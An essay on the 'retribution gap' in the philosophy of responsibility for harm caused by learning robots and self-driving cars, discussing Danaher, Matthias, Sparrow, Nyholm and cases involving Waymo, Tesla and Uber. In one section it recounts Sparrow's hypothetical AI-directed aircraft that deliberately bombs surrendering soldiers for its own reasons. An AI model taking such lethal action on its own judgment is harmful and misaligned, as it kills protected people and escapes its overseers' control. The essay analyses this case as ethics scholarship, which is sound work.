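# The retribution gap: when a robot causes harm and nobody deserves the blame

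## What is the retribution gap, and how does it differ from Matthias's responsibility gap?

The retribution gap arises when an autonomous machine causes harm and people want to punish someone for it, but nobody deserves punishment. The legal scholar John Danaher named the problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Suppose a self-driving car's software, which has been learning from traffic, produces a manoeuvre that its makers neither intended nor could have foreseen, and the car injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian, the pedestrian's family and perhaps much of the public want to punish someone. But software cannot deserve punishment, and the makers in this case have done nothing to deserve it either.

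The name comes from retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, in proportion to their wrong, whether or not the punishment deters or reforms anyone. Retributive blame marks its target as deserving punishment, so it fits only a culpable target. Danaher takes the test of culpability from criminal law. The person must have intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it, or been grossly negligent, and ordinary negligence is not enough.

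Twelve years earlier, in the same journal, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly be held responsible. The two gaps are easy to confuse, partly because "responsibility" has many meanings.

### Causing harm, deserving blame, bearing the burden

Danaher, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguishes three senses of "responsibility". Causal responsibility is a link between an agent's conduct and an outcome. Moral responsibility, which he treats alongside legal responsibility, also requires that the agent be a proper subject of blame. That depends on whether the agent had the right mental capacities and exercised them at the time. Liability is the burden the agent must then carry, which is mostly compensation to the victim in civil law and mostly punishment, meaning suffering and public condemnation,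 in criminal law.

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, is to blame for it, pays compensation and goes to prison. Because one person is responsible in all these senses, there is seldom any reason to distinguish them.

A person can cause harm without deserving blame, even when no machine is involved. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes a scientist carrying a tube of toxin when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but hardly anyone would condemn her as they would a terrorist who dropped the same tube on purpose. With robots, such cases could become routine. A self-driving car that causes an injury lacks the capacities that would make it blameworthy, and although its makers have them, the car's independent operation separates their decisions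 from the collision.

A retribution gap requires that there be no culprit, not merely that the culprit be hard to find. The same chapter contrasts the responsibility gap with stepping in chewing gum, where someone is to blame but has long since walked away, and with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. So many people had contributed to that disaster that dividing the blame was very difficult, but there were people to blame. If a car company had hidden a known defect, the crash would leave no retribution gap, however long investigators took to find out.

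### Autonomous power

None of this arises if the machine is only a tool. To judge when a machine is more than a tool, Danaher uses a measure from the computer scientist Thomas Hellström called autonomous power. *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) defines it as how much an agent can do on its own, counting its actions, its interactions with its surroundings and its decisions. Hellström introduced the term because the usual definitions of autonomy give odd results. Under them, a landmine is fully autonomous because it senses its environment and acts without human involvement. But its autonomous power is very low, because it can only explode, and only in response to one trigger.

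A self-driving car brakes, steers and accelerates across a wide range of settings, so it ranks far higher in autonomous power. A remotely piloted drone looks more like a robot than a landmine does, but a human pilot makes its decisions, so Danaher gives it no autonomous power. Hellström gives even a crossbow a little, and he places a remotely operated armed robot low on the scale but above zero. There is no gap on either view, because the pilot can be held responsible if the drone kills someone unlawfully.

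### Matthias on control

Matthias began from the condition that people can justly be held responsible only if they have control, which means knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely, and having real alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, this condition lets us assign responsibility to either the maker or the user. The manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in the operating manual what the device will do. For a candle, common knowledge takes the place of a manual, so I am at fault if I burn my house down with one, unless the candle explodes. In that case the manufacturer is at fault, because no user could have planned for it.

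Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement, because the rules they act by change after they leave the factory. Matthias's household example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own gait, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Another example is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but that proof doesn't let it control what the lift does on a particular occasion.

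Matthias traced how programmers lost control through successive programming techniques. A programmer who writes every statement can inspect and explain each one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its designer can only probe with test cases. With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while it works, the designer must allow errors because the system learns by making them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution generates the program.

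Users also lack sufficient control over some machines, which run too fast for a person to follow or have information that their operators lack. Matthias gives the example of a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the system's purpose. He concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take on the responsibility. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

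In a footnote, Matthias allowed that the manufacturer of the lifts might still be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but he set this aside as a different point. It deserves more attention, because people do control the decision to sell, and anyone who wants to trace the blame back to a human being will start there.

### Sparrow's weapon

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the system did this for reasons, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or the killing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom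 a court should charge when an artificial intelligence does it.

If the programmers warned the military about the weapon's limits, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it. More importantly, a really autonomous system can make choices its programmers did not predict, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but the more the weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for the result. An officer who orders artillery fire, by contrast, accepts the risk that shells, which do not select their targets, will land in the wrong place.

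The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fit subject for punishment or reward, and that punishment, on the accounts he finds most plausible, must make its subject suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it or scrap it. He wrote that such measures might satisfy "our psychological need for revenge", but they would not punish a machine that could not suffer. The machine's suffering would also have to move people as human suffering does, so that if the machine later turned out to be innocent, they would feel they had wronged it and owed it something.

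Sparrow's closest human comparison for an autonomous weapon is the child soldier, who acts too independently for any adult to fully control the result but understands too little to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow argued that war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that deploying such weapons would be unethical. Kneer and Christen (2023) later turned his scenario into an experiment in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*.

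### Paying the victim and punishing the culprit

Sparrow mentions revenge in passing. Danaher makes the desire to punish his subject, and to isolate it he first separates punishment from compensation.

If the injured pedestrian sues the car's manufacturer for negligence, they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard that duty demands. The duty is fairly easy to establish, and Danaher cites *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 decision in which a manufacturer owed a duty even to a consumer who had not bought the product herself. It is harder to show that the company fell below the standard of care, because many legal tests depend on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and it may not have been able to foresee behaviour that the car learned on the road. In that case, nobody is legally obliged to pay for the pedestrian's injuries, which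 is called a compensation gap.

Lawyers have several ways to close it. Strict liability makes the company pay without proof that it could have foreseen the harm. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for what another does. A social insurance fund could pay victims directly, and the rules on keeping animals offer another model. Any of these might get the pedestrian compensated, but in Danaher's view none of them produces a person who deserves punishment. Strict liability, for example, drops the question of fault, which retributive blame requires.

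Others have since adopted the distinction. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a report for the European Commission on autonomous vehicles that lists a culpability gap, where nobody is morally to blame, separately from a compensation gap, where nobody is available to pay damages.

Danaher grants that Sparrow came closer to his own position than Matthias did, but he names three differences. First, he is concerned with everyday robots, while Sparrow writes about weapons and the principles of just war. Second, he points out that the psychological desire to punish can conflict with the moral theory of punishment, but he doesn't object to autonomous robots as Sparrow does to autonomous weapons. Third, he wants to trace how this conflict affects law and society, while Sparrow and Matthias both insist that the gap urgently needs filling.

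Danaher and Matthias have come to disagree more sharply about whether responsibility gaps are bad. By 2022 Danaher was arguing that some are welcome, because they can relieve people of choices that leave a moral stain whatever they decide, such as which patient gets a ventilator. Matthias sees no such benefit. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he described the gap as "widening into a responsibility abyss".

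The second difference is less clear. Danaher's six-step argument still depends on the moral claim that neither the robot nor its makers deserve the blame, a claim he defends by adapting arguments from Matthias and Sparrow. Kneer and Christen reconstruct his argument as the older responsibility gap with an added premise about human psychology. Their reconstruction seems right, because if Matthias and Sparrow are wrong that nobody deserves the blame, Danaher's argument is undermined too.

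### Was Matthias worried about who pays?

Danaher also thinks his point is new because, he writes, Matthias does not distinguish between kinds of liability, and Matthias's comments suggest more concern with who will pay for what robots do than with who deserves retributive blame.

Later authors mostly read Matthias differently. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. A culpability gap opens when nobody can legitimately be blamed, as after a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own actions to others, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain decisions to citizens, and an active responsibility gap opens when engineers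 and users lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci place Matthias's paper under culpability. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, likewise take his definition to be about moral responsibility.

Matthias's text gives Danaher some support. Matthias says in his first footnote that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. His lift example concerns financial damage. He also says that when a remotely controlled vehicle is lost on Mars through nobody's fault, society collectively bears the cost, and a footnote mentions taxation and insurance as ways of spreading it.

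The rest of the text counts against Danaher's reading. On the first page Matthias explains responsibility partly through what the philosopher Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, and he lists resentment, gratitude, censure and praise, which are not ways of deciding who pays for damage. In a footnote to the lift example he remarks that where the law finds nobody liable, one can still ask who is morally responsible for the damage. On closer reading, the insurance footnote also counts against Danaher, because Matthias already had a way of paying for accidents that are nobody's fault and still thought that learning machines posed an unsolved problem. He was troubled by the injustice of holding people responsible for what they could not control.

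Danaher is right that Matthias did not separate compensation from blame, but wrong, or at least ungenerous, to suggest that compensation was his main concern. Danaher can still claim novelty, because Matthias asks whom it would be just to hold responsible but does not explain how strongly people want to punish or what happens when they cannot.

Recent definitions have blurred the distinction between the two gaps. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign and how much strong intuitions demand. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and defines the responsibility gap as a tendency to punish that has no suitable candidate, which is nearly the same as Danaher's retribution gap, although it uses Matthias's term.

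Either gap can exist without the other. A society whose members felt no urge to punish anyone for robot accidents would have a responsibility gap but no retribution gap. Conversely, suppose the makers of the self-driving car carelessly skipped a routine test that would have caught the fault. They can be censured and sued, which closes Matthias's gap. But ordinary carelessness does not meet Danaher's standard of culpability, so a pedestrian who wants to see somebody go to prison would still find nobody who deserves it.

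## How does Danaher argue that robots will open this gap?

Danaher sets out his argument in six steps. In plain words, they are:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, either that agent or someone who answers for it. Many philosophers think this is the right thing to do.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more harm.
3. So people will want to blame and punish robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
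4. But neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and there is no such person, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from steps 3, 4 and 5. Step 5 is close to a definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a claim about human psychology (step 1), a forecast (step 2) or a moral claim about who deserves what (step 4). Danaher admits that moving between what people want and what is right is an "awkward dance".

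### The desire to punish

For step 1, Danaher first points out that people readily see agency where there is none. Some researchers on religion think the human brain has a "hyperactive agency detection device", which responds to anything that seems to move by itself. They use it to explain belief in spirits. People with this tendency will probably see an agent behind a car that swerves into a pedestrian, though Danaher doesn't treat the tendency as essential to his case.

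Every human society seems to have practices of blame and punishment, and in experiments people give up their own money to punish those who break a group's norms. Brain studies suggest that punishing activates reward circuits, so it probably feels good. This evidence doesn't show that people punish because they think the target deserves it. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* describes a laboratory game in which people pay to anonymously punish someone who has mistreated a third person, and explains their behaviour as a way of deterring threats to themselves.

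Danaher relies on a 2008 review by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley to show that desert is what matters to people. He had already discussed the review in a blog post, *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014). In one of the experiments, participants were told only that a crime had taken place and could choose what else to learn about it. On the first choice, 97% picked information relevant to retribution over information relevant to deterrence or to keeping the offender from offending again. On the second and third choices, 64% and 57% did. In another experiment, participants set punishments for ten crimes ranging from petty theft to assassination. They based the punishments on the gravity of the crime and largely ignored how likely the offender was to reoffend. Even when the researchers told them to disregard retribution, they gave some weight to how serious the crime was.

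People's stated views on punishment turned out to be a poor guide to how they punish. Participants who said they believed in deterrence punished almost exactly as everyone else did. Other participants could send offenders to a purely restorative court, which tries to repair the harm without punishing anyone. They accepted this for Halloween mischief but not for attempted rape or murder.

In the blog post, Danaher had doubts about these studies. The participants were mostly American college students, although one comparison he found with Canadians and Germans showed little difference. Carlsmith and Darley also assumed that desert and good consequences are rival reasons for punishing, so that one must outweigh the other when they conflict, and Danaher wondered whether a different design would give different results. Two years later, in the paper, he called the evidence strong and left these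 doubts out.

Kneer and Christen object that the evidence for innate retributivism is mixed, citing the psychologist Fiery Cushman. His *Punishment in Humans* (2015) argues that many of our intuitions about punishment fit a simple evolutionary model, in which punishment evolved to teach social partners how to behave in future. I don't think this damages step 1 much, because Cushman is explaining why people have these intuitions. A woman can feel that a burglar deserves prison even if that feeling evolved because punishment taught people to behave differently.

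*Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* raises a more specific difficulty. Its experiments covered 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 Americans. Both groups wanted victims repaid in the same kind of thing they had lost, and they wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more. They also wanted penalties on top of repayment, and heavier ones for repeat offenders and deliberate wrongs. If the desire to punish is partly a desire to see the victim compensated, then compensating an injured pedestrian might satisfy some of it, and the retribution gap would be less separate from the compensation gap than Danaher supposes. The desire to punish should also be weaker when nobody meant any harm, as in most robot accidents.

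A larger problem is that the studies in Carlsmith and Darley's review all concern crimes or other wrongs. They show how people treat a wrongdoer, but not whether people look for one after a machine has an accident. Danaher's argument also requires the desire to punish to persist after people learn that nobody was to blame, but one might expect it to fade, because the same studies found that people adjust punishment to how blameworthy the offender is.

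### More robots, more harm

Danaher thinks the forecast in step 2 holds even though safety is one of the main reasons for building robots. He argues that even a very safe robot will sometimes cause harm, and that if robots take over enough of what people do, a small risk per task will still add up to more harm caused by robots. Robots had already caused harm when he wrote. In 2015, for example, a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany.

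Driverless cars show how the total number of crashes can rise even when the crash rate falls slightly. According to the robotaxi company Waymo, by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Multiplying the two figures gives about 180 injury crashes. Six months earlier, Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles and 0.71 injury crashes per million, or about 120 crashes, so the total had risen by half. These figures include crashes that were other people's fault, and they leave out freeways.

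"More harm" in step 2 has to mean more harm caused by robots, because total harm may well fall. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same miles. So a city that switched to robotaxis could have far fewer injured people overall, but a larger number with nobody to punish for their injuries.

Danaher also doubts that engineers could build a morally perfect robot. People disagree about which rules are right, and most rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. A robot that learns rules from examples may pick up on a feature of its surroundings that its trainers overlooked. And some people will want robots for morally dubious purposes.

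### Why the robot does not deserve blame

Danaher defends step 4, the moral core of the argument, separately for robots and for their makers. He assumes that a robot can cause harm. To meet his test of culpability, the robot would also need the right mental states, such as knowledge that its action could cause harm. Some philosophers add that it would have to be conscious of the relevant beliefs and intentions.

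Danaher gives several reasons for doubting that robots can meet this standard. One is the old objection that running a program could never amount to having a mind. People's beliefs and desires are about things in the world, but on this view, a computer's states are about something only because people interpret them that way. Saying that a chess program "wants" to take the queen is only a manner of speaking.

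His next reason is about engineering. Programs that play chess or recognise faces work by extracting patterns from huge amounts of data, and they do this best when they don't imitate human thinking. Such a program could be very good at reaching a goal without any part that corresponds to a belief or an intention. Even a robot with a humanlike mind might lack any sensitivity to moral reasons. This reason is weaker than the philosophical one because it depends on how engineers currently build these systems, and they could build them differently.

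He also compares robots with corporations, which courts can convict of crimes. The penalty is usually a fine and occasionally dissolution, and people tend to find this unsatisfying. After the 2008 financial crisis, much of the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks. The comparison suggests that punishing a robot would also leave people dissatisfied. But it doesn't show that the robot is innocent, since even a fully deserved punishment can leave people dissatisfied.

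### Why the makers do not deserve it either

If punishing the robot is pointless, people will turn to the manufacturers and programmers. Danaher accepts that they may deserve blame when the robot is simple, follows fixed rules and has only a few creators. He sees two obstacles to blaming them when the robot is more sophisticated.

Danaher first argues that a robot's behaviour may have too little to do with its makers' decisions. Machine learning already produces behaviour that programmers did not expect. Danaher thinks this will become more common as learning improves, and as engineers assemble robots from ready-made packages of code and connect them to other complicated systems. If the programmers of Matthias's robot dog had no idea that it could learn to gallop, they didn't intend it to run into the child and weren't recklessly indifferent to the danger, so they are not culpable on Danaher's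 standard.

Makers can't keep using this excuse, however, because once a robot has misbehaved in some way, they can expect it to do so again. In May 2026, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones, and it then filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California. As Popa reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026), the state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo said the incident caused no injuries, but if one of the cars had hit a road worker, nobody could have called it unforeseeable. Whether anyone at the company was culpable would have depended on what they had done about the problem since May.

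The second obstacle is that whatever blame remains may be too weak to match the harm. Retributivists want punishment to be proportionate. If a robot kills someone and its designers are only slightly at fault, they don't deserve the punishment people think is right for a death. Danaher adds that large teams build sophisticated robots, and no single member controls the final product. At best, he says, many people then share a weakened blame.

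Each member of a large engineering team is less to blame because each knows little about the whole system and has little control over it. The number of people involved does not by itself reduce anyone's blame. If five people plan a murder together, each of them is guilty of murder, and a sixth accomplice would not make the others any less guilty. Similarly, having a thousand colleagues would not excuse an engineer who knew that the brakes were unsafe and kept quiet.

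Danaher considers one more argument for blaming the makers, which is that it may be reckless, or grossly negligent, to build any highly autonomous machine that could hurt people, whatever it goes on to learn. He rejects this for two reasons. We don't blame the makers of other useful devices when people misuse them. And it would probably be unfair to punish designers for machine behaviour that they could not reasonably have expected, because under retributivism people should get what they deserve and no more.

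Neither reply is quite convincing. When someone misuses a device, that person is to blame, but there is no such person when a robot goes wrong by itself. Designers may not foresee a particular accident, but they know that there will be accidents. Waymo states on its safety page that more driving means more collisions.

Danaher would do better to say that recklessness normally involves knowingly taking a risk without good enough reason. A company has a good reason to put its cars on the road if they injure people much less often than human drivers do. But if a company's robots are more dangerous than the people they replace, it lacks that reason, and its managers might well deserve punishment.

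### How many cases does step 4 cover?

Danaher words step 4 without exceptions, writing that neither the robots nor their makers "will be appropriate subjects of retributive blame". But when he explains the step, he calls it "relatively modest". He accepts that it may sometimes be right to blame a robot or its makers, and says only that this will be difficult as robots gain autonomous power. In his summary, he writes that there will be no fitting target "in many cases".

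So Danaher defends a weaker claim than the one he states. The weaker claim still supports the conclusion that a retribution gap can arise, because a single robot accident with an angry public and no culprit is enough to create one. But it doesn't show that robot accidents in general will leave such a gap. Kneer and Christen include this limit in their own version of the argument, writing that "in certain situations" nobody can justly be held responsible.

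"Difficult" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the culprit is hard to identify or that nobody deserves the blame, and only the second leaves a retribution gap. Danaher's points about unforeseeable learning and weakened blame do concern what the makers deserve. But they apply only where the makers could not have foreseen the robot's behaviour or had too little control over it, and he gives no way to estimate how often that will happen.

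### A gap that no retributivist need worry about?

Danaher raises an objection to step 5 on behalf of retributivists. For them, something has gone wrong only if a person who deserves punishment escapes it. But if step 4 is true, no such person exists. On this view, justice has not failed when the robot dog runs into the child and nobody is punished, even though the child's parents may be furious.

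Danaher agrees that this is how a retributivist should see it. He replies that the unsatisfied desire can still lead to things a retributivist must condemn, above all the punishment of innocent people. I think the reply works, but it changes the argument. The gap now matters only because of what people may do when they can't find a culprit, and no longer as a failure of justice in its own right.

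The exchange also makes it clearer how much the argument depends on retributivism. Danaher reports that many philosophers of criminal law, including Michael Moore and Antony Duff, hold this view, and he thinks this makes the gap more worthy of attention, but he doesn't argue that they are right. Kneer and Christen describe him as a retributivist, but nothing in his paper commits him to that. The view is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* mentions the suspicion that the intuition behind it merely reflects what Nietzsche called *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, fear, cruelty, envy and similar feelings.

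Danaher's argument needs retributivism's standard of desert, which separates the murderer from the unlucky programmer, and the fact that many people and legal systems accept that standard. If the critics are right that nobody ever deserves to suffer for what they have done, his conclusion would still hold, because people would want to punish someone after a robot accident and nobody would deserve it. But the same would be true after every ordinary murder, so robots would no longer be a special case.

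### What Danaher expects to happen

Danaher predicts three consequences. The first is moral scapegoating, in which people satisfy their desire for retribution by blaming someone or something that doesn't deserve it. Courts might stretch the idea of gross negligence to cover a programmer who took every reasonable precaution. Manufacturers might also exploit this desire by designing robots to attract blame that the company deserves.

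Kneer and Christen suggest treating these as separate dangers, since people can misplace blame by accident and others can misdirect it on purpose. They add that the public may mistakenly condemn an innocent engineer, or let a guilty one off because it has already blamed the machine. The second mistake should worry even those who think a human is always at fault.

The second consequence is a loss of trust in the law. Danaher draws on the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban, who hold that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about which acts are wrong and how severely to punish them. If the courts keep departing from those intuitions, people may stop respecting the law, and some may take revenge themselves. A retributivist could answer that the public should learn to accept that some harms have no culprit. Danaher doesn't object to that, but he points out that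 someone would still have to bring about this change in attitude.

Some evidence supports the claim that people share these intuitions. Jones and Kurzban's *Intuitions of Punishment* reports remarkably high agreement about how to rank wrongs by blameworthiness, at least when the wrongs involve physical harm, taking property or cheating in an exchange. But people can agree that robbery is worse than shoplifting without agreeing that someone must go to prison when a robot injures a child and nobody has done wrong. Danaher offers no example of a robot accident that has reduced public trust in the courts, so the claim that such accidents will do so remains a conjecture.

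The third consequence is an opportunity for opponents of retributivism. The legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argue that intuitions about punishment depend on culture and can change. If they are right, people might become less attached to retribution as more harms occur with no one to punish. Reformers who want the law to concentrate on preventing harm might then find people more willing to listen.

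The last two predictions are in tension. If people's intuitions are too rigid to adapt to robots, the law risks losing public trust and the reformers have little chance. If the intuitions can change, the reformers have a better chance, but the public may also get used to accidents without culprits and go on trusting the courts. Both predictions could still come partly true if, for example, attitudes change slowly and trust suffers in the meantime. Kneer and Christen also see a risk that attitudes could change too much. People used to blaming nobody for what robots do might stop wanting to punish even the makers who deserve it.

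## Can a person or the robot itself deserve the blame after all?

### Giving the robot a commander

Under the military doctrine of command responsibility, a superior answers for wrongs that subordinates commit. Danaher considers Hellström's idea of extending this doctrine to robots. If a company such as Google released an autonomous machine, its senior managers would then answer for what the machine did.

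This would be a new rule, unlike the suggestion that courts stretch the existing idea of gross negligence, and everyone in the business would know about it beforehand. Danaher thinks managers would then have a reason to hold back dangerous robots or fit them with a kill switch. If something still went wrong, the managers would, in his view, be more fitting targets for retributive blame because the law had warned them.

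A warning does not always make punishment deserved, however. Suppose a country announces that the head of any robot company will go to prison if one of its machines kills someone. A woman who then takes such a job can't complain that she wasn't warned. But if she does everything possible to make the robots safe and one still kills a cyclist, she has done nothing wrong and doesn't deserve prison, even though she accepted the risk of it.

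The law could instead announce duties, such as investigating every near miss and withdrawing any robot that keeps making the same mistake. A manager who knowingly ignores these duties is reckless, so she meets Danaher's test of culpability and deserves punishment for her own neglect. Managers who fulfil them remain blameless, even if their robots injure people.

Under a stricter rule, the United States tried and executed Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese troops in the Philippines during the Second World War, for war crimes his troops committed. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. The verdict strikes many people as unjust, and later versions of the doctrine are more lenient. Danaher fears that with robots, a strict rule would punish managers who don't deserve it, while a lenient one might again leave nobody to punish.

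He has two other doubts. The first is that heavy penalties might deter companies from building self-driving cars that would save lives, and he asks whether the retribution gap is serious enough to justify that risk. That risk may be a good reason not to punish managers, but it has no bearing on whether they deserve punishment. His second doubt is that command responsibility needs a commander, and scattered networks of programmers can now develop robots without any clear hierarchy. This matters for some open-source projects, but much less for a company like Waymo, whose executives can decide where its cars may drive. Yamashita's case is the most damaging of the three objections because it concerns whether commanders deserve punishment.

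### Nyholm's supervised machines

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that there is much less room for a gap than Danaher and others think, because they picture the robot as acting on its own. He grants that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and obeys traffic rules, under the supervision of people who can stop it or change its software. Unlike a responsible adult, it can't defend its conduct or respond to criticism with reasons.

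Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and checks the work, the two are collaborating, even if the child does most of the raking. The car is like the child raking leaves, because its passenger decides where to go and other people decide how safely it should drive.

Nyholm illustrates who is responsible in such a collaboration by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we blame the adult, because the adult started the robbery and supervises it. He applies the same reasoning to cars like those in two crashes in 2016. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. When a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some of the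 responsibility. Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, because the driver supervises the Tesla, while engineers monitor and update the Google car.

He doesn't accept unpredictability as an excuse. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does. For Nyholm, the difficult question is which human is most responsible, and he suggests asking:

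- Under whose supervision and control is the car operating?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

He would also ask who owns the car and what role each person has, since people can have responsibilities without being in direct control.

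The bank robbery is an easy case because the adult intends the crime. Suppose instead that the child raking leaves suddenly swings the rake and injures a neighbour. The parent was in charge and may owe the neighbour an apology and the medical costs, but a parent who was watching carefully hardly deserves prison. Similarly, the person most responsible for a car crash may be only slightly at fault, well short of Danaher's standard.

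Nyholm accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots. He limits his argument to machines that people can control, even if only indirectly, and can update or at least stop. But a company that can correct a car's software after a crash may have had no way to prevent that crash.

### When the answers point to different people

Roos de Jong replied to Nyholm in 2019 that each of Nyholm's questions may have a different answer. One person may be able to stop the car, another may be able to update its software, and a third may be best placed to watch it. De Jong uses Nyholm's own example of an owner who sends the car to the grocery store while the manufacturer determines how it gets there. If the car crashes, the owner and the programmers have each been working with the car but not with each other. They have different interests and no common superior. Nyholm had admitted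 that such cases are very difficult and left them unsettled.

De Jong concludes that a gap can remain even after investigators have identified everyone involved. The investigators would still have to work out who is responsible for what, and the portions of blame would have to add up to the right total.

Suppose a self-driving car kills a cyclist, and an inquiry gives 20% of the blame to the driver, who was slow to take over, 30% to the software team, which tested too little in the rain, and 50% to the manufacturer, which released an update too early. The shares add up to 100%, but they only compare the three parties with one another. If all three were slightly careless, there is very little blame to divide. The percentages could be the same if all three had known that the car would probably kill someone and hadn't cared.

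The total blame people deserve need not match the harm, because several small acts of carelessness don't become a murder when a cyclist dies. Some people think carelessness is worse when it causes a death, but even on their view someone must have been careless. The cyclist's family may still want a punishment that reflects the death. If the three parties deserve only mild punishment, no way of dividing the blame will give the family that, so the retribution gap remains.

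A real jury has had to divide responsibility in this way. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the case of George McGee, who was looking for a dropped phone when his Tesla ran a stop sign and hit a parked car, killing a bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon. Although the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla only 33%, it awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, on top of more than $42 million in compensation. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury decided Tesla's design and introduction of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. A judge later let the verdict stand.

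### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Criminal prosecutors faced a similar problem after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine what she was or that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. The authorities said Vasquez was looking down and streaming a television show on a phone, but her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for work.

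Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune 2019). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but her letter gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

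The Uber crash was not a retribution gap, because at least one person was at fault. Nyholm's questions point to Vasquez, who could watch the road and stop the car, and to Uber's engineers, who understood how it worked. De Jong's difficulty is smaller here than in the grocery-store example, because Vasquez and the engineers worked for the same company.

Federal investigators considered Vasquez's failure to monitor the road the main cause, but they listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Polk's decision doesn't settle whether any manager deserved punishment, because it concerned the corporation and came without an explanation. If the law had required managers to supervise the testing, prosecutors would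 have had to ask what the managers knew about inattentive drivers and what they did about it.

### A robot that can be at fault

Sparrow held that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023), the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that future military robots could deserve blame even if they felt no pain, and that there would be reasons to punish them.

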